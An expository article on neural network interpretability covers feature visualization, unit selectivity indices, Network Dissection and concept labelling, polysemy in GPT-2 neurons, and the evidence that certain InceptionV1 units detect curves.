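Geirhos and colleagues point out that photographs aren't immune to manipulation either. The theorem also applies to photographs if a researcher looks only at those that activate the unit most and least. Sampling across the whole range partly addresses this, because it shows how the unit responds between the two extremes.

Defenders can also say that the human tests used a method from 2017, and there are better ones now. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Thomas Fel and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at the value typical of natural images and adjusts only how the waves line up, so the optimiser cannot add extra fine detail. Participants in the study still found a vision transformer harder to interpret than two convolutional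 networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximising the activation with matching real images. It collects real images that suit the unit, records how the activations in earlier layers are distributed, and adjusts a synthetic image until its own activations have a similar distribution. An image covered with repeated eyes doesn't match, because real photographs don't produce so many strong responses at once.

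To compare the methods, Görgün and colleagues made images for the class units of several networks. They then checked how often the network itself, and separately the image-and-text model CLIP, assigned an image to the class it was supposed to show. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Images | Correct according to ResNet-50 | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Olah and colleagues | 21% | 7% |
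| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | not given | 69% |

In the first row, most of the images that the older method optimised for one class activated another class more strongly, even in the network that guided the optimisation. Görgün and colleagues chose the settings for the competing methods, so the exact gaps may somewhat overstate VITAL's advantage. However, in a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's images as closer to the given words and reference photographs, and their own descriptions of the images were closer to the true class.

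VITAL gets these results partly by starting from real photographs that activate the unit. Whatever usually accompanies the cause in those photographs can therefore enter the image too, a problem synthetic images were meant to avoid. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by weighting each earlier activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, which in one of their examples removes grass from the picture of an animal's ear. Methods that use an image generator to make their images realistic have a similar problem, because a convincing detail may come from the generator rather than from the network under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed penalties introduce their own biases, and proposes a generator-based method, EnergyDPS, as more faithful. The main user study of VITAL compared it only with other synthetic methods,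 so the study did not test whether the new images help people predict a unit's responses better than nine ordinary photographs do.

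## How is a unit's selectivity measured?

A unit's preferred images suggest what it responds to, but they don't show how strong or exclusive the preference is. To measure this, researchers compute a selectivity index from the unit's activations on a large set of labelled images. They use several different indices, which can give very different scores for the same unit. One unit in a well-known image classifier scores 0.93 on one index and 0.01 on another, although both have a maximum of 1.

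### The main indices

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, wanted to know whether selective units matter to a network's performance, and needed a number for selectivity first. They adapted an index from neuroscience:

class selectivity index = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average on all the other classes. The index is 0 if every class has the same average and 1 if only one class activates the unit. It makes sense only for non-negative activations, since otherwise the denominator can be close to zero. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) computes it after the activation function.

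Papers name these measures inconsistently. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) calls the same formula class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS). *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses "class selectivity index" for a different measure, based on the labels of the images that activate a unit most.

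Because the index depends only on averages, very different units can get the same score. As Gale and colleagues point out, a unit that responds to only one image scores 1, and so does a unit that responds strongly to every image of one class and to nothing else. A unit that averages 0.9 on one class and 0.8 on the rest scores only 0.06, even if every image of the first class activates it more than any other image does. The index is also low for a unit that carries a little information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, lowered units' class selectivity but increased the information they carried about the class.

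Precision is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one class. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues had people interpret the 60 images that most activated each unit, and called the unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. Precision doesn't depend on how the unit responds to the rest of the class, so a unit can have perfect precision and still not respond to most of the class. Recall measures the share of the class's images that activate the unit above a chosen threshold.

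The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures selectivity without a threshold. It equals the probability that a random image of the class activates the unit more than a random image from outside the class, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. Since each comparison pairs one image from the class with one from outside, the AUC doesn't depend on how rare the class is.

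Lifetime sparseness comes from neuroscience and needs no labels at all, so, as *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* notes, it works for any type of stimulus. If rᵢ is the response to stimulus i out of n, then

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n).

Lifetime sparseness is 0 for a unit whose responses to four stimuli are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and 1 for a unit whose responses are 4, 0, 0 and 0. Responses of 2, 2, 0 and 0 give 0.67, whether the two effective stimuli are two dogs or a dog and a teapot. A high value therefore shows that few stimuli drive the unit, but not that those stimuli have anything in common. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* distinguishes lifetime sparseness from population sparseness, which uses the same formula to describe how many units respond to one stimulus.

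### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes of 50 images each, and a unit's average activation is 5.0 on class A and 0.5 on every other class. Its class selectivity index is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82, which suggests that the unit specialises in class A. Now suppose that the unit's activation exceeds 8 on 25 of the 50 images in class A and on 1 per cent of the 49,950 other images, which is about 500. Class A then accounts for only 25 of the roughly 525 images with activations above 8, or about 5 per cent.

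The remaining indices depend on the full set of activations. Let half the images in class A have an activation of 9 and half an activation of 1. Of the other images, let 1 per cent have an activation of 9, 41 per cent an activation of 1, and 58 per cent zero. These numbers reproduce the averages above and give the following results:

| Index | Value |
|---|---|
| Class selectivity index (CCMAS) | 0.82 |
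| AUC for class A | 0.89 |
| Recall of class A above 8 | 0.50 |
| Precision for class A above 8 | 0.05 |
| Lifetime sparseness over the 50,000 images | 0.80 |
| Lifetime sparseness over the 1,000 class averages | 0.07 |

Precision is low because class A is rare. If the dataset had 50 images of class A and only 50 others, about 98 per cent of the images with activations above 8 would come from class A, while the class selectivity index and the AUC would stay the same. The precision of 5 per cent is still almost fifty times class A's share of the dataset, so a high activation is strong evidence for class A, though far from enough to identify the image as class A.

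The two lifetime sparseness values differ because most single images barely activate the unit, whereas 999 of the 1,000 class averages are equal. A published value means little unless the study also reports what it used as a stimulus, such as a single image or a class average.

### Does AlexNet contain object detectors?

Gale and colleagues compared these kinds of measures on AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They ran the ImageNet photographs through it, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and examined 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. Besides precision and CCMAS, they used several measures from signal detection theory. They also applied the strictest possible test, which a unit passes only if every image of one class activates it more than any image from another class does.

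No unit passed the strictest test. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest CCMAS of any hidden unit was 0.94, yet the favoured class made up only 11 of the 100 images that activated that unit most strongly. The favoured class often scored only slightly higher than the next one. One unit had a CCMAS of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly, at 14 per cent.

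Another unit would count as a Monarch butterfly detector by Zhou's standard, since 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly are Monarchs. Its CCMAS is also high, at 0.92. But those 59 are only about 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset, and 72 Monarchs don't activate the unit at all. To separate Monarchs from other images, Gale and colleagues then chose the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall plus the share of non-Monarch images below the threshold, minus 1. The unit's informedness there was fairly high, at 0.82, yet about 99 per cent of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs.

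That 99 per cent makes the unit look less selective than it is, because only about one image in 580 is a Monarch. A threshold that lets through a tenth of the other images admits about 72,000 of them and at most 1,241 Monarchs. Informedness weights the two rates equally however rare the class is, which favours low thresholds like this one. But a higher threshold wouldn't make the unit a good Monarch detector, because it would exclude most of the Monarchs. In the whole sample, the best unit by this measure ranked only 8 per cent of its class above every image from other classes.

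The team also asked volunteers whether synthetic images made for AlexNet's units showed a recognisable object, animal or place. For 59 per cent of the output units, at least 80 per cent of viewers said yes. The same was true for fewer than 5 per cent of the units in either hidden layer tested. When people agreed on an object in a hidden unit's images, it usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

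Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They suggest that a unit should count as a detector only if, at some threshold, it responds to more than half of the images in a class and most of the images it responds to belong to that class. This standard is reasonable, and none of their units comes close to meeting it. Jeffrey Bowers, one of the team, had earlier found units with perfect selectivity for letters or words in small recurrent networks that had to hold several items in memory at once. AlexNet only has to recognise one image at a time, which may explain the difference, as may its much greater size.

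The study doesn't rule out units selective for something other than an ImageNet class. A unit that responded perfectly to orange-and-black wing patterns would be a poor Monarch detector. Gale and colleagues think the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is merely more common in Monarchs. Finding such a feature requires labels for more than whole objects.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled such labels. Their dataset, Broden, combines several collections of images and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. In most of the images, people had marked exactly which pixels belong to each concept. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method scores a convolutional unit against a concept in four steps:

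1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the concept's mask, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Over all the images, divide the number of pixels in both the unit's mask and the concept's mask by the number in at least one of them.

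The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, it gets the label with the highest score. This cut-off is lenient. If a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 2,000, and they share 200, the IoU is 200/2,800, or 0.07. The unit counts as a detector even though its mask misses 90 per cent of the concept and 80 per cent of the mask lies outside it. But a much higher cut-off could exclude units whose masks lie entirely inside the concept, because a unit's mask covers only about 0.5 per cent of all pixels. If the concept covers 5 per cent, such a unit has an IoU of only about 0.1.

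Bau and colleagues had human raters check Network Dissection's labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. The extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), divides these into 114 units for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. Raters accepted Network Dissection's label for 71 per cent of the 194 units, compared with 91 per cent for the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, where nearly all the interpretable units responded to colours or textures, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

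Gale and colleagues tested nearly fifty units that had passed the cut-off for "bus" in three networks. Each responded more strongly, on average, to buses than to other things. But for every unit, at least 40 of the 100 ImageNet photographs that activated it most were not of buses, and for some units none of the 100 were of buses. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a few of these may have had a bus in the background. Even so, passing the cut-off doesn't make a unit a reliable bus detector.

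The most important experiment in the original study tested whether individual units are more interpretable than random combinations of units. Earlier researchers had reported that the two were equally interpretable. If so, a unit's label would be little help in understanding how the network organises what it has learned. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of the scene network's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, so it lost no information, and adjusting the next layer could undo it exactly. With just two units, one for dogs and one for cars, a rotation by 45 degrees would produce (dog + car)/√2 and (car − dog)/√2, and the first would respond to both dogs and cars.

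After the rotation, the layer matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. This is good evidence that AlexNet's units match nameable concepts far better than random directions do. It doesn't show that units match concepts better than all other directions, because the experiment compared them only with random ones.

What a network learns to detect also depends on its task. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no units for colours, presumably because it never received colour as input. Among scene and object classifiers, the newer ResNet matched more distinct concepts than AlexNet. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that newer models are no easier to interpret, because a wider layer can match more concepts without having clearer units. When Bau and colleagues tripled the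 width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it also matched more concepts.

### Beyond a fixed list of concepts

Network Dissection can only give a unit labels from Broden. If a unit responds to something else that people would easily recognise, it gets a low score or the nearest available label. For example, raters described one unit as a window detector, while the method labelled it "chequered". The pixel masks are also expensive to make, which limits the number of labels.

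Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced INVERT in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. The method needs only a label for each whole image, rather than masks, and chooses the concept, or logical combination of concepts, with the highest AUC. They tested it on the output units of image classifiers, whose correct classes are known. For ResNet-18, INVERT found the correct class for 73 per cent of the units, compared with 19 per cent for Network Dissection.

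However, the description with the highest AUC is not obviously the best account of a unit, because it tends to be very narrow. For one ResNet-18 unit, "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but covered only 0.3 per cent of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required a description that covered at least 1 per cent, they got a broader one about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82.

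La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used a segmentation model to generate the concept masks instead of relying on human annotations. The user supplies any list of concepts, the model marks where each one appears, and a search finds the combination that overlaps most with the unit's activations, such as "(cat and white) or dog". They also divide each unit's activations into five ranges and explain each range separately, so the result doesn't depend only on the strongest responses. For the highest range in one scene classifier, the average overlap (IoU) was 0.079 with machine-made masks and 0.070 with human ones. The machine-made masks therefore reduced overlap little, if at all, but overlap was low with both kinds.

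*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed list of concepts. Its program starts with a handful of ImageNet labels and the unit's average activation for each. A language model uses these scores to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the program records how strongly they activate the unit. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best concepts, and the program selects the concept with the highest score. One unit that first appeared to detect pool tables responded more strongly to weightlifting. On average, about a quarter of the concepts found this way were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

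The evaluation of LINE is less convincing than the method. Much of it relies on *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that generates pictures of a proposed concept and checks whether they activate the unit more than other images do. For units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.97. But the correlation between a unit's activation on an image and how well the image fitted the label averaged only 0.08, the highest of the four methods compared on that network. A second model judged the fit, and its errors may partly explain the low correlation. Still, a label can have an AUC close to 1 and be a poor predictor of the unit's response to an ordinary image.

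### Can the scores detect a wrong label?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores by corrupting correct labels. One test removed a concept's label from a random half of its images, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The other added as many false labels as there were true ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests.

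Most of the scores failed. The worked example shows why AUC can't detect a description that is too narrow. If a random 25 of the 50 images in class A lose their label, the remaining 25 still average about 5.0 and outrank other images about as often as before. The AUC and the class selectivity index therefore hardly change, but the IoU between the labelled images and those above 8 falls by half, from about 0.045 to 0.023.

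Precision among the top images has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalize a label that is too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs and cats, "animal" fits all its strongest images as well as "pet" does. In the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, this score never fell when they added false labels. They call it recall because they treat the unit's activation as the truth and the label as the prediction. Another problem with benchmarks that use generated pictures is that they count all other images as lacking the concept, even if some contain it.

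Only five scores passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. On units with a known function, Pearson correlation was best at identifying the right label. Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. That IoU passed supports Network Dissection's use of it, but doesn't justify the method's cut-off or its list of concepts.

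### Words and meanings in GPT-2

A misleading list of concepts can make a simple neuron in a language model look complicated. Suppose a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers. It may simply respond to the word, but a researcher who sorts the sentences by meaning will call it polysemantic, because loans and rivers are unrelated.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how common this is, using 407 words with at least two clearly different meanings. They compared the MLP activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. From the average overlap in each condition, they calculated

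R = (word only − meaning only) / (both − neither).

R is (W − M)/(W + M), where W is the amount a shared word adds to the overlap and M is the amount a shared meaning adds. It is 0 if the two matter equally and 1 if only the word matters. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If the two effects simply add together, an assumption that fitted the data well, the shared word accounts for about 87 per cent of the combined effect in the first layer and about 65 per cent in the last. A shared word mattered more than a shared meaning in all nine models tested, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

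Some of this is expected because both uses of "bank" enter the model as the same list of numbers. R is already 0.71 for those input lists alone. It rises slightly in the first layer, which Ait Hou and Hwa take as a sign that the network amplifies the effect, but it falls to 0.63 by the second layer and never returns to its starting level. GPT-2 therefore seems mostly to reduce an effect that comes from its input.

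They then selected single neurons that responded steadily to a given word and more strongly to it than to other words, without using any information about meaning. In GPT-2, 67.3 per cent of these neurons barely distinguished the word's two meanings, with average activations less than half a standard deviation apart. Only 0.1 per cent separated the meanings by more than two standard deviations. Among neurons that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word.

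This 57 per cent applies only to a dataset built from ambiguous words, and the effect on the overall count of polysemantic neurons is much smaller. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard measure for word identity, they reclassified 6.5 per cent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and 10.4 per cent on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covers only the fifty strongest detectors for each word. About nine in ten neurons stayed flagged, so word identity explains some of the apparent mixing in GPT-2, but probably not most of it.

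Like neurons, the directions found by a sparse autoencoder can fail to separate the meanings of an ambiguous word. In GPT-2, this was true of between 18 and 32 per cent of the directions active for these words, and an autoencoder with four times as many directions did no better. A more direct way to check whether a neuron tracks a word or its meaning is to change the word and keep the meaning. If a neuron responds to both uses of "bank" but not to "lender" or "shore", it is probably tracking the word.

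## What does it take to show that a unit detects curves?

A selectivity score compares a unit's activations with a label, but it can't show why the unit responds. A stronger case needs several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. The fullest case so far concerns ten units in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) outlines seven arguments that each of these units detects curves of a particular orientation, and the team at OpenAI spent months working through them.

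The team chose curves because researchers disagreed about which features single units detect. Nearly everyone accepted that units in the first layer of a vision model detect edges, but many doubted reports of units for ears, cars or faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, so sceptics might accept that a unit detects them, or at least say exactly where they disagreed.

### The claims about the ten units

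The ten units are in mixed3b, the network's fifth layer, which is still an early one. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and slightly more strongly if the two sides of the boundary differ in colour. Each has a preferred orientation, meaning the direction in which the curve bulges. Curve orientations cover the full 360 degrees because a curve bulges the opposite way after half a turn, whereas a straight line looks the same.

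It is fairly easy to show that a strong activation of any of the ten units in "Curve Detectors" reliably indicates a curve. The paper makes four further claims that are harder to establish. The first is that the curve itself causes the activation, rather than something that often appears with curves. The second is that the units respond to curves of many radii, regardless of colour, brightness or texture, and the third is that together they cover every orientation. The fourth and most contentious is that the units are "pure", meaning that they have no meaningful second function.

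### Photographs from the whole range of activations

The team started with feature visualization. The synthetic images always showed curves, even when the objective included a term that rewarded diversity. For another unit in the network, the same procedure had produced cats, foxes and cars. This is good evidence that the curve units don't respond about as strongly to anything else, but they could still respond weakly to something unrelated.

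To check the weaker responses, the team studied one of the ten, unit 379, on photographs from ImageNet. They looked at the unit's weighted sum before the activation function turns negative values into zero. The sum averages about −200 and is positive in only 11 per cent of cases. Random photographs from across the range showed a steady progression:

| Weighted sum | Typical photographs |
|---|---|
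| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the synthetic image |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs, or curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Many of the photographs that activated unit 379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To test this, the team traced each activation back one layer. Each term in the unit's weighted sum gives the contribution of one earlier unit, so the team could identify the main contributors and synthesise images of what they respond to. These images showed curves, which suggests that unit 379 responds to the clocks' round edges.

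Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", without seeing their activations. The sample included a fixed number of photographs from each interval of the unit's activation range. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Some photographs that activated the unit had seemed to contain no curve, but tracing their activations back revealed faint ones. Cammarata had trouble judging these by eye, partly because looking at hundreds of curves had begun to cause afterimages. The team suggested that the unit might be better than a person at finding faint curves.

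That suggestion goes a little beyond the evidence. The images come from the contributions of earlier units, many of which respond to lines and small curves. The images would therefore tend to show a curve whenever those units were active, even in response to noise. They help explain why unit 379 was active, but they aren't an independent check on whether the photograph contained a curve.

### How much of the unit's output comes from curves?

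The unit is usually inactive, and most of its positive activations are weak. Strong activations are so rare that they don't show up on an ordinary plot of how often each activation value occurs. The team therefore also weighted each activation by its size, which shows how much it contributes to the unit's average output.

The team found that positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which a share e⁻ᵗ of activations exceed t times the average. Those activations provide (1 + t)e⁻ᵗ of the total output. For t = 3, the activations above three times the average are only about 5 per cent of the positive activations but provide about 20 per cent of the output.

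By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of unit 379's output. The team considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and noisy images. They may be right, given the faint curves that Cammarata missed, but that is a large share to explain this way, and the labels come from one person and cover only one unit. Having a second person label the same photographs would have helped estimate the error rate.

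The unit may also miss too many curves to meet the standard that Gale and colleagues proposed for a detector. When we allow for how rare strong activations are, most curves in the dataset seem to produce weak activations or none. The team gave no precision or recall figures because they thought labelling errors would dominate them. So, at least for photographs, their evidence supports "a strong activation means a curve" much better than "a curve produces a strong activation".

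### Drawn curves and angles

Photographs rarely contain a clean curve on its own, so the team wrote a program to draw them. Physiologists had used similar drawings to find curve-selective cells in animals. The program varied the orientation and radius of each curve, and the drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on photographs. This is the most direct evidence that curves themselves cause the activation, because the drawings have none of the things that can accompany curves in photographs, such as clock hands or fur. Further drawings confirmed that colour and brightness made little difference.

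A unit that responded to any line of the right slope might also respond to these arcs. The team tested this with angles, each made of two straight arms. Angles activated the units, particularly when one arm lay along the preferred curve, but more weakly than arcs did. Activation was highest when the two arms together best matched the curve, and it rose further as the team gradually rounded the corner. Straight edges also produced a partial response within a narrow range of orientations, which makes some sense because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius.

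The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The units respond to a wide range of radii, but unevenly, and the team called them fragile.

### Tuning curves for a whole family

To plot tuning curves, the OpenAI team rotated photographs that strongly activated one curve unit and recorded the activations of all ten. Each unit's response was roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, the next unit's began.

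Rotating photographs chosen for one unit and measuring how the other nine respond tests how the units are related, which studying each unit separately can't do. If the ten units responded to unrelated things that happened to include curves, the photographs would not activate the others in order as they turned. A unit that responded to fur texture would barely change its response during the rotation.

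The team plotted each unit's responses to the drawn curves as a radial tuning curve, a circular plot in which distance from the centre shows how strongly the unit responded to a curve facing that way. Curve units in the two layers before mixed3b have an "echo", a weak second response to curves facing the opposite way, but the ten units in mixed3b have none. These ten are spaced unevenly rather than every 36 degrees, with two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. The team noted that other units in the layer, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill these gaps.

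### How earlier units build a curve detector

The evidence so far covers only the units' inputs and outputs. In an artificial network, researchers can also read the weights and check whether they would produce the observed responses. The first layers contain units that detect edges at different angles. These feed into units that detect lines and small curves, which provide most of the input to the ten units in mixed3b.

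The connection from one early curve unit to one of the ten is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position. If the two units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve of that orientation, so a small curve at any point along it raises the sum. If the early unit prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along that curve are negative.

Suppose the early unit for small arches has an activation of 2 at each of five points along the path, and its weights there are all +1, so the sum is 10. If small bowls appear at those points instead, the early unit for bowls activates just as strongly, but its weights are −1, so the sum is −10. A straight line barely activates either unit, so the sum stays near zero. These invented numbers give the same order the team found in the photographs, with well-aligned curves highest, then lines, then opposing curves.

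The same pattern of weights recurs in rotated form for the other curve units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this with the equation

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

where x is an image, f(x) is the list of the curve units' activations, and g is a rotation. The equation means that rotating the image has the same effect as moving the activations along the list. With four units for curves facing up, right, down and left, an image might give (9, 1, 0, 1). After a quarter turn clockwise, it would give (1, 9, 1, 0). The ten real units follow this rule only approximately, partly because of the gaps between them.

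The weights follow a matching rule in which the connection between two units depends only on the difference between their orientations, apart from the rotation of the weight grid. Four early units and four later ones have sixteen connections between them, but the rule reduces these to four patterns. Olah and colleagues illustrated the rule with curve units they had selected for clean weights and even spacing, so a random pair would probably look messier.

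They also trained a new network in which half the units had to come in sixteen rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but it learned curve units much like those in InceptionV1. They counted this as a successful prediction, but the success is limited because they had built the rotated copies into the design, and training determined only that curves would be copied. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, later reported a related regularity in autoencoders trained on synthetic images, where a single matrix could explain how activations changed as images rotated.

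### Writing the weights by hand

An explanation of a set of weights can sound convincing and still leave out something essential. In the follow-up study, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation by building curve detectors from scratch, setting the weights according to their account of the algorithm without copying the trained ones. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes the result as a reimplementation of hundreds of units over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. Such a program can set all of the roughly 50,000 weights only because so many of them are rotated copies of a few patterns.

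The team compared the artificial units with the natural ones on drawn curves and found that the artificial units approximated the natural responses across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the algorithm the team described is enough to detect curves, a standard most explanations of a unit don't have to meet.

However, the artificial units were less robust to changes in colour and texture. So the hand-written circuit explains the natural units' preference for orientation well, but explains less well their claimed ability to respond to curves of any appearance. Some of that tolerance presumably depends on wiring that the team left out. The team also doesn't understand the role of the many small weights into the curve units in the trained network. The comparison used drawn curves, so it doesn't show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the artificial units in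 place of its own.

### Are the units pure?

All ten units respond weakly to some edges and angles, but the team called them pure because these responses follow from how the units detect curves. An edge partly matches a unit's pattern of weights, so it partly activates the unit. By this definition, a unit is impure only if it responds to something its main function doesn't explain.

This definition is sensible, but it makes purity depend on the explanation as well as the responses. Someone who described unit 379 as a detector of "boundaries of roughly this slope, preferably curved" could count edges as part of its main function. The drawings somewhat favor the team's description, since rounding off an angle steadily raised the activation. But they don't show which description better fits the weak responses that make up much of the unit's output.

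Another problem is that the curve units respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, an effect the team calls combing. Nobody knows why this happens. Wheels and clocks often have such lines, so the preference may simply reflect the curves in photographs. It may also be a side effect of an easy way to wire the units. The team also considered that combing might let the network use curve units to help detect fur in some contexts, which would give the units something close to a second function.

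Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their arguments don't fully rule out a rare second kind of input that activates the unit. The evidence supports their conclusion that any such input must be rare or produce weaker activations, but that conclusion doesn't justify calling the unit a "pure" curve detector.

In the next layer, it is harder to say what counts as a curve unit. Unit 406 in layer 4a appears to respond to upward curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it seems to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The team preferred to call it a tilted-circle detector and admitted that the choice was partly subjective.

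### An easy case that took months

The team expected to understand the curve units in a week, but it took them months, and they did the full hand-labelling only for unit 379. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 units by Olah's count, so nobody is going to study them all this way. In the same 2020 talk, Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. That claim must rest on a much lower standard of evidence than the one they applied to curves.

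The team said that the basics were clear at first glance, from a synthetic image and a few photographs, and that the months of work mostly added detail. This was true for the curve units, but it isn't a good reason to trust quick labels in general, because curves are an unusually easy case. Anyone can draw a curve and rotate it, and the units are close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace their inputs all the way back.

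There is some evidence that the approach works on less obvious units. Olah and colleagues report that all seven arguments apply, with small changes, to another family in the early layers that they had not expected to find. These units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which may help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. For a unit that responds to dogs' heads, they suggest using a three-dimensional model to produce views from different angles, but they concede that some of the tests take a lot of effort for such units. There is also no simple scale from "dog's head" to "not a dog's head" along which to plot a tuning curve.

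### Curve detectors in other networks

A detailed account of curve units would be of little general interest if they appeared only in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in networks trained to recognise places rather than objects. They called this evidence anecdotal because they hadn't compared the units systematically. Units in different networks can respond to many of the same images for different reasons, and only the work on InceptionV1 includes the full set of tests.

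Comparisons with animals support the same conclusion. *Zoom In* notes that neuroscientists have reported curve-selective cells too, and *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* reports that a network trained to classify images developed shape preferences like those in V4, the intermediate visual area that Lad and colleagues studied. One group also found combing in a monkey. The synthetic images that most excited one of its V4 cells included a circular shape with lines sticking out of it. The similarity is striking, but a single cell is weak evidence that brains and networks detect curves in the same way.

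### The missing curve detectors

The tuning curves of the known curve units left gaps in the circle of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the same layer to find directions, which are weighted combinations of units, and tested them on the same kind of drawn curves. Some directions closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves at orientations where no single unit did.

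If none of the ten curve units responds to a curve in one of the gaps, a direction that does respond to it must draw on other units in the layer, because no average or other weighted sum of those ten will respond. For example, if one unit responds to curves facing left and curves facing up, and another responds only to curves facing up, subtracting the second from the first leaves a response only to curves facing left, which neither unit has alone.

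Gorton found something like this for unit 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third came from a flaw in the method, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties for using many directions at once. As the penalty rose, the third direction weakened and the other two strengthened. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but the penalty itself could have produced the cleaner split, so the result doesn't prove that the network treats the two curves separately.

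Gorton describes the study as a very early report, and it offers examples rather than a systematic survey. Its main autoencoder covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, the one where curve units are concentrated. In later tests across all branches, even the most concentrated direction had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in that branch, so the first search may have missed other curve directions.

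Gorton's results leave the conclusions about the ten original units mostly unchanged. They don't contradict any of the tests on unit 379, and some of the new directions confirm that the known units match something the network represents. But a list of the units that detect curves doesn't fully describe how the layer represents curves. Even if a researcher labeled every unit in the layer correctly, the list would have no entry for some orientations of curve that the layer carries information about.

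It is less clear how to describe unit 359 itself. Gorton thought it was probably a case of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Cammarata has since moved away from that explanation, and an October 2026 essay quoted in *I Can See Everything* argues that superposition did not cause the mixed responses in early models such as this one.

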